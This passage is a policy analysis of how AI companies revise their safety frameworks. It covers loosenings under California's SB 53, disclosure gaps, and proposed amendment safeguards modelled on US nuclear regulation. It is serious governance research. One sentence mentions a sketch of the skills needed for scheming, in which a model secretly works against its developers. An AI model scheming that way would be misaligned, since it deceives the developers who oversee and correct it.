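| Change | In the RSP | In the compliance document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified the threshold for automated research | 2 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 67 days |
| Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons | 26 May 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 13 days |
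| Revised the threshold for automated research again | 8 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 16 days |

During these gaps, Anthropic apparently had one definition in its voluntary policy and another in its legal framework. The July change made the threshold harder to meet. In the compliance changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic said it made the change "to align with updates" to the RSP. A reader has to consult the RSP's changelog to learn why the company wanted the new definition. Anthropic therefore loosened the voluntary document first and the legal one afterwards, and SB 53 did not prevent it from adding the looser definition to the text that the law enforces.

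When a company moves a commitment from its voluntary framework to its compliance document, the commitment gains legal force but may lose detail. Version 2.2 of the RSP required Anthropic to develop plans for security audits, which it expected to include sampling its controls to check that they worked and hiring "industry-renowned" experts to attack its systems. The compliance document, where Zhu found the surviving commitment, describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The Attorney General can enforce this wording, but Anthropic could satisfy it with much less than version 2.2 described.

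If a company moves a commitment from its compliance document to its voluntary one, SB 53's penalty for breaking that commitment no longer applies. The company must publish a justification within thirty days if the change to the compliance document is material. This rule doesn't require a justification for dropping a voluntary promise that was never in the compliance document.

Readers can easily miss such moves. Zhu found that companies had moved eight commitments to another document or to a list of non-binding recommendations, and had clearly announced only two of the moves. Zhu counts all eight as loosenings, which is debatable when the new document is legally enforceable. Excluding all eight barely changes the overall share of loosenings.

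### Do penalties lead companies to promise less?

A penalty for breaking a framework gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Suppose one company promises an outside test before every release and skips it once, while another promises only to consider outside tests and never runs any. Only the first company risks a penalty, even though it was more careful.

Some wording in OpenAI's compliance document fits this worry. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, and OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but this wording does not commit it to continuing that cautious practice. Other statements are firmer. For example, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although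 it judges for itself what is acceptable.

The evidence from other companies is mixed. Fear of a penalty could explain why xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonesty six months after SB 53 took effect, though xAI gave no reason. Microsoft's move to yearly reviews could have the same explanation, but Meta added specific test scores to its framework in April 2026.

Zhu found that loosening made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards. If the law had made companies much more cautious about what they promised, that share should have risen. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the companies and the kinds of revision differed between the two periods.

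The penalty is also probably too small to be the main cause. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the publicity of a lawsuit is a bigger threat than a $1 million penalty. Keeping separate voluntary and legal frameworks reduces even that risk, because the company can make ambitious promises in the voluntary one without risking a penalty for breaking the legal one. The public learns more about what the company intends, but the state has less power to hold the company to it.

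### Did companies disclose more after January 2026?

Zhu also compared how completely companies reported their revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. In the three earlier revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies failed to clearly announce 92 of 153 material changes, or 60%. In the five later ones, they failed to clearly announce 160 of 239, or 67%. The share of material changes that the accounts did not mention at all rose from 23% to 35%.

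These figures provide no evidence that disclosure improved, but they are too limited to show that the law failed. They cover only eight revisions, and the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later one. Microsoft's account was the least complete, so including it raises the later figure regardless of the law's effect.

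Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's later account was less complete than its earlier one, while Google DeepMind's was more complete. For the two combined, the share of changes without a clear announcement was nearly the same before (61%) and after (63%).

January 2026 is also an imperfect dividing line because the EU Code dates from 2025. For Anthropic, Zhu measured changes to the RSP, but the company meets its duties under SB 53 mainly through its compliance document. Testing whether the law made that document easier to follow would require comparing its successive versions, and Anthropic has withdrawn three of the four.

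## What amendment procedure would make a framework credible?

A credible procedure would show outsiders every change, make loosening slower than tightening, and stop a company from loosening a rule for a model it is already testing. Companies could adopt this procedure now. But a company that can amend its framework can also amend the procedure, so the strongest rules need support from outside the company, preferably a law.

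### Rules that make changes visible

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment, including whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. For example, OpenAI could have written in April 2025 that it had weakened its promise on access for outside researchers and quoted the old and new wording side by side. California asks companies to justify their changes, but a company can explain why it changed its framework and still leave out much of what changed.

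A company should publish a redline with the list, because the redline shows changes that its staff overlooked or thought unimportant. Readers can use the list to find the marked passages that matter. Zhu warns that a company could follow the rule in form only, by publishing a redline that marks every edit without flagging the material ones. A company could also mislabel a change. Anthropic arguably did this in version 2.0 of the RSP, when it excluded some state attackers from its security standard and called the change a clarification. Readers with both documents could at least dispute the label.

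The list would also help auditors, who check what a company does against what it has promised. An auditor who has only the current text won't know which commitments the company has loosened without reporting it, and will treat the looser versions as the normal standard. But even a clear list can't stop a company from loosening its commitments.

Readers can check a list of changes only if they have the old text, so developers should keep a permanent archive. The company would keep every version online at a fixed address, assign a new version number whenever it replaces a file, and publish each file's hash so that anyone could detect later changes. Anthropic already keeps earlier versions of the RSP and their redlines on one page, but it withdrew three versions of its compliance document. A company could guard against this by depositing copies with a library or a regulator, though an archive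 is useful only if someone compares the texts.

A notice rule would require a company to publish the new text and the list of changes perhaps 30 days before a loosening took effect. California allows the company to publish them up to 30 days afterwards. Advance notice would let employees, customers and outside experts object while the company could still reconsider. OpenAI gave partial notice in August 2026 by announcing that it was rewriting its framework, but it published no draft, so nobody could comment on particular changes.

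A company doesn't have to listen to the comments. It can also avoid the delay by giving notice early enough that the looser rule is in force when a model is ready. The notice periods for frequent small revisions would also overlap. Anthropic issued versions 3.2 and 3.3 of the RSP 27 days apart, so with 30 days' notice it would have had to announce the second before the first took effect.

Fixed review dates address a different problem, which is that outsiders can't tell a stable framework from a neglected one. Several developers promise yearly reviews, but they should also publish the result, even if it is only a sentence saying they found no reason to change the text. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports the criticism that frameworks lack clear mechanisms for regular updates, and proposes linking updates to safety cases. A company would write a safety case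 at set points in a model's development, then adjust its safeguards, and if necessary its framework, based on the case's findings and the level of confidence in them. This would tie revisions to evidence as well as to fixed dates. A company could still use either kind of review to loosen its commitments.

### Rules that slow or block loosening

A company could let its chief executive tighten a rule the same day, but require a two-thirds board vote to loosen one. Anthropic came closest to having separate procedures like these in 2023, with its exception for extreme emergencies.

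It can be hard to decide whether a change tightens or loosens a framework. Some changes do both, and a company could attach an unpopular loosening to a popular new safeguard. The company should split such a change in two or treat all of it as a loosening. Someone who didn't draft the change should settle doubtful cases. Even then, requiring more directors to approve a loosening achieves little if they usually agree with management.

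A lock would keep the old rules in force for any model the company was already assessing. If a company loosened its security standard in May, a model already in testing would still have to meet the old standard, and the new one would apply only to later models. This would remove the main reason to change a rule at the last minute. No major developer appears to have adopted such a lock.

The lock would need a clear starting point, such as the first test against a capability threshold. It would have to cover later versions of the same model, because otherwise a company could fine-tune the model slightly and call it new. It would also have to apply to each model separately. Large developers nearly always have some model in testing, so a ban on all loosening during tests would be permanent in practice. With separate locks, a company could still loosen a rule for its next model before it started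 testing that model.

A developer could also require a body independent of management to approve amendments. Anthropic already has a candidate in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company must consult on amendments but can overrule. Most developers would have to create such a body. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve developers 0% for oversight by a body outside the board. The body's members would need access to the evidence, their own advisers and protection from dismissal by management. Even then, they might approve whatever the executives proposed, or block a justified loosening of the framework.

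An outside reviewer has less power, since the company can go ahead after a negative opinion. But a reviewer with access to confidential evidence could tell the public things that aren't clear from the text, such as whether the company currently meets the rule it wants to loosen. The review would have to appear before the amendment took effect. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who should have "employee-like access" under the plan Amodei set out in autumn 2026. These evaluators could also examine amendments.

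Reviewers also need the freedom to publish. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks in 2025 and found no promise that outside evaluators could report their findings without interference. Anthropic has since given that right to the reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers are also scarce. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that broader outside review isn't feasible yet because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI responds that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them.

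Finally, a company may sometimes need to loosen a rule quickly, for example if a filter against biological weapons is blocking hospitals during an outbreak. It could make an emergency change at once, provided the old rule returned automatically after 60 days. To keep the change, the company would have to go through the normal procedure. Renewals should be limited, or an emergency change could last for years. Expiry also can't undo some actions, such as releasing a model's weights.

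### How nuclear plants change their own safety arrangements

US nuclear regulation offers a working example of a rule that allows some changes freely and requires approval for others. A plant operator describes its plant, its procedures and its analysis of possible accidents in a safety analysis report. Under a regulation called 10 CFR 50.59, it may change what the report describes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets one of eight criteria. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs a licence amendment before it makes a change that would:

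- make an accident it has already analysed more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
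- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from a method of evaluation used in the safety analysis.

Suppose an operator wants to replace a cooling pump. If the new pump is as reliable as the old one and does the same job in the same way, the operator can generally install it without approval. If the new pump is clearly more likely to fail, the operator has to apply to the NRC first.

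The last criterion covers changes to how the operator calculates risk, because a new pump might look adequate only under a different calculation. The operator may change part of its method without approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", meaning that the plant doesn't look safer than before merely because of the new calculation. It may also switch to a method that the NRC has already approved for that purpose. Any other change of method needs approval. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that replaced a hard test with an easier one would have to consider whether its model looked safer merely because the test had changed.

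The operator decides for itself whether a change meets any of the criteria, but it must write down its reasons. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation, so the NRC can later challenge a poor judgement.

The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) rewrote the criteria because operators had applied an earlier version inconsistently. The NRC deliberately left operators little freedom to adopt methods that gave less cautious results.

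It now wants to relax the rule. In July, the NRC (2026) announced a large package of reforms under an executive order from President Trump. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* explains one proposal, which would let operators use numerical estimates, such as how often the reactor core is likely to be damaged, to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They would still have to maintain safety margins and several layers of protection. Another proposal would let operators change their methods without approval if the NRC had already approved their process for checking that such methods are reliable.

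In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order, so the proposals on plant changes were apparently still pending.

The NRC might relax the rule too far, but the operators can't relax it themselves. The NRC had to publish the proposed text with its reasons and allow 45 days for comments. An AI company that finds its own amendment procedure burdensome can change it without asking anyone outside the company.

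### What AI developers would need to use such a rule

| In nuclear regulation | Counterpart for AI | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A safety analysis report that forms part of the basis for the licence | A safety report that a regulator accepts as the starting point | Partly: Anthropic's Risk Reports cover similar subjects, but no regulator has to accept them |
| Accidents the operator has already analysed | Agreed threat scenarios | Partly: Meta uses them, but there is no common list |
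| Estimates of how likely and how serious accidents are | Estimates of the risk from each scenario | Barely |
| Design limits for barriers | Minimum performance for safeguards | Partly: Meta publishes illustrative test scores |
| Methods that the operator can't freely replace | Tests that the developer can't freely replace | No: developers choose their own tests |
| A regulator that can refuse a change | The same | Not in California; the EU's AI Office could object in some cases |

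Estimating risk is the hardest part. Nobody can say whether a change causes "more than a minimal increase" in risk without a rough idea of the risk before the change. Stelling and colleagues scored every developer below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

Pistillo proposes that standards bodies divide each dangerous ability into the smaller skills a model must have first, which he calls precursory capabilities. If all developers tested for the same skills, a regulator could see whether one of them had made its tests easier. So far, he and a colleague have published only an illustrative sketch of the skills needed for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Until better measures exist, a regulator could ask simpler questions, such as whether a change removes a safeguard, raises a threshold or replaces a test with an easier one.

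The nuclear approach has a large advantage over the other rules because it covers what operators do as well as what they write. An AI company can replace a safeguard with a weaker one, or reinterpret an ambiguous word, without amending its framework. Rules about amendments don't cover such changes, but a rule based on risk would. But the reporting interval would have to be much shorter than in the nuclear industry, since Anthropic, for example, issued eight new versions of the RSP in less than 21 months.

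### How the rules would have affected five revisions

The table applies the rules to the main loosening in each revision, except in the rows on lists and archives, which cover the whole text. The main loosening is the narrower security standard in RSP 2.2, the end of the pause commitment and the rules that supported it in RSP 3.0, the new threshold for automated research in RSP 3.4, the weaker testing duties in OpenAI's revision, and the decision to allow the deployment of High models with safeguards in Meta's. The table assumes that each rule was already in force, that the company followed it, and that the company published its new text on the actual date.

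| Rule | RSP 2.2 | RSP 3.0 | RSP 3.4 | OpenAI version 2 | Meta 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redline and list | Little: redline already public | Exposed 58 changes not clearly announced | Little: redline already public | Exposed 24 such changes | Exposed 54 such changes |
| Permanent archive | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Exposed the unannounced edit of early 2025 |
| 30 days' notice | Delayed until after Claude Opus 4 | Delayed to 26 March | Delayed to 7 August | Delayed until after o3 and o4-mini | Delayed to 7 May |
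| Two-thirds board vote to loosen | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Possibly blocked | Possibly blocked |
| Lock for models under assessment | Blocked for Claude Opus 4 | Delayed for any model in testing | Blocked for models in the August Risk Report | Blocked for o3 and o4-mini | Delayed for any model in testing |
| Independent consent | Possibly blocked | Possibly blocked | Possibly blocked | Possibly blocked | Possibly blocked |
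| Outside review | Exposed whether security met the old standard | Exposed which reasons were new | Exposed whether models met the April definition | Exposed tests OpenAI had skipped | Exposed how Meta chose its pass marks |
| Fixed review dates | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, or an earlier revision | Nothing, or an earlier revision |
| Expiring emergency changes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
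| Approval based on risk | Delayed for approval if theft became more likely | Delayed for approval of the new testing rules | Delayed for approval | Delayed for approval | Delayed for approval |

The entries on votes and consent are guesses, because the companies haven't published how their boards voted or what the trustees advised. Anthropic's policy already required board approval, so a higher threshold would probably have changed little there. At OpenAI, the chief executive could approve the revision without a board vote.

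The lock would have made the clearest difference. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to protect Claude Opus 4 against a wider range of insiders or wait to release it. Its security may already have been good enough, in which case the lock would have required nothing more. Anthropic would also have had to assess its July models under the April definition of automated research. METR's estimate was just below the limit, so the company would have had to argue a very close case in public.

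Neither a lock nor a notice period would have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment, because the company had been considering for about a year whether to drop it and could have waited another month. Only a body with the power to reject the change might have preserved the commitment, and it might also have agreed with GovAI's researchers and accepted the change.

The nuclear approach would also have affected version 3.0 less than one might expect, because Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it was already using. Anthropic would have needed approval for its changes to the testing rules, such as dropping the fourfold trigger. A regulator would have to make a promise about the future, such as the promise to pause, a condition of a licence in order to protect it, like the technical specifications of a nuclear plant.

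### Would strict rules make frameworks worse?

If a company can't easily withdraw a promise, it may avoid making a firm one. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks already rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A strict amendment procedure would give companies another reason to use such language.

This objection is strongest for promises that companies haven't made yet. For existing ones, the procedure can count a change from "will" to "may" as a loosening, so a company can't avoid the rules by making a promise vaguer later. The procedure can also apply its strictest rules to a short list of core safeguards, such as filters against known biological weapons, and let companies replace their test tasks more freely. A company would then have less reason to fear that a precise promise would tie it to an outdated test.

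Firmer promises also seem feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on each of their criteria would score 54%, compared with the median of 18%. Companies may still decline to adopt those practices, so the law may need to set minimum contents as well as a procedure for changing them.

Another objection is that strict rules would delay improvements. The NRC makes this argument about its own regulation. It says computer models have improved greatly since the 1990s, but operators may avoid the better ones because they would have to apply for a licence amendment to use them. AI tests go out of date much faster, so the problem would be worse for AI companies.

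Most improvements would not have to wait if companies could tighten rules immediately. Companies could also replace a test without approval if they showed that the new one was at least as strict, as the nuclear rule allows for some methods. A regulator could also approve a company's process for designing tests, then let the company change individual tests under it. The NRC is proposing something similar for nuclear plants.

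Some delays would still do harm. Karnofsky thought that parts of Anthropic's old security standard drew staff away from more useful work, and in such a case loosening a rule can make a company safer. But a month's delay usually does little harm when a company has been debating the change for much longer.

### What stops a company from amending the amendment clause?

A company could promise 90 days' notice before weakening its amendment procedure. If it wanted to loosen a rule for a model due next week, and the procedure prevented this, it would have to wait 90 days before removing the procedure. But the promise would be voluntary, so the board could ignore the waiting period, though it would face criticism. To prevent this, the procedure needs an anchor, meaning something outside the framework that the company's leaders can't change by themselves.

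A **statute** binds a company most strongly, because the company can't repeal it. California already requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and legislators could also require them to list changes and give notice before loosening a framework. Zhu points out that the EU's AI Office receives every update from companies that sign the Code of Practice. Without any new law, the office could therefore measure how many changes each company leaves unannounced. Amodei's proposals for US legislation include auditing and embedded evaluators, and the auditors could also check amendments.

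A statute has two main weaknesses. Companies can keep their most ambitious promises in a voluntary document that the law may not cover, and governments can relax the law, as in the NRC's proposals. But a government usually has to relax a law in public and more slowly than a company can edit a policy.

A **contract** is quicker to arrange. A company could promise a large customer or a government buyer that it would not loosen certain safeguards without consent, and the buyer could cancel or sue if it did. But a customer that wants the new model may be happy to agree to change the contract. A non-profit evaluator would be a better partner because it has less interest in the product. It would need enough money to sue, and the company would have to accept a penalty large enough to deter a breach. The parties would also have to publish the relevant terms so that the public could rely on them.

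A **charter** is the founding legal document of a company, and changing it normally takes a shareholder vote as well as board approval. The charter could require the board to get an independent body's consent before loosening listed safeguards. This requirement would be much stronger than one the board could amend alone. Shareholders might remove it if it became expensive, but in a company with many owners they would have to do so openly. Technical details change too often for a charter, so the charter should protect the amendment procedure and leave the thresholds and tests in the framework.

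**Securities disclosure** can reveal changes to a framework but can't prevent them. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors, so it has a strong reason to report facts that might affect its value. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, apparently before it told the wider public. But these rules protect investors, who may welcome a looser framework. A company can also warn that it might rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did, and then rewrite it without having misled anyone.

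The charter is the best of these anchors for a company that wants to bind itself before any law requires it, because a charter can give an independent body the power to refuse amendments. A contract depends on the other party's interests, and securities rules only require disclosure.

### What developers could do now, and what needs a law

Developers could adopt the following rules without waiting for legislation, or for better ways to measure risk.

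| Rule to adopt now | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Publish a redline and a list of every material change with its direction | Some staff time, and bad publicity for unpopular changes |
| Keep every version online with its hash | Very little |
| Give 30 days' notice before loosening | A month's delay, and rivals learn of the plan early |
| Apply no loosening to a model already under assessment | Staff must follow two sets of rules at once, and a faulty rule may hold up a model |
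| Publish the result of a yearly review | Very little |
| Let emergency changes expire after 60 days | The company may have to reverse a useful change |
| Apply the notice rule to the amendment procedure itself | The company can't quickly relax a procedure that works badly |

Making the list would take less work than it sounds. Zhu did something similar for twelve revisions, working alone with help from a language model. A company knows its own text far better and would usually have only one revision to describe.

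The lock is probably the most burdensome of these rules. If a company discovers that a required test is useless, it might still have to run the test for every model it is already assessing. It could reduce this burden by allowing a replacement test that an outside reviewer confirms is at least as strict.

Companies could adopt some of the stronger measures voluntarily, but they could also drop them, so these measures are dependable only if the law requires them.

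| Rule that needs a law | Main cost |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to list changes and give notice before loosening | Companies may promise less |
| Independent consent before a company loosens core safeguards | The body may block a justified change |
| A published outside review of each major loosening | Fees, delay, and a greater risk of leaks |
| A regulator's approval for changes that raise risk | Expert staff, possibly months of delay, and harm if the regulator judges badly |

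Legislators don't have to introduce all these measures at once. California could require a list of changes and earlier publication by amending its existing rule on material modifications. Neither measure would require the state to judge whether a model was safe, but approval based on risk would. A regulator that began making those judgements before it had reliable tests and enough experts might give official approval to dangerous changes.
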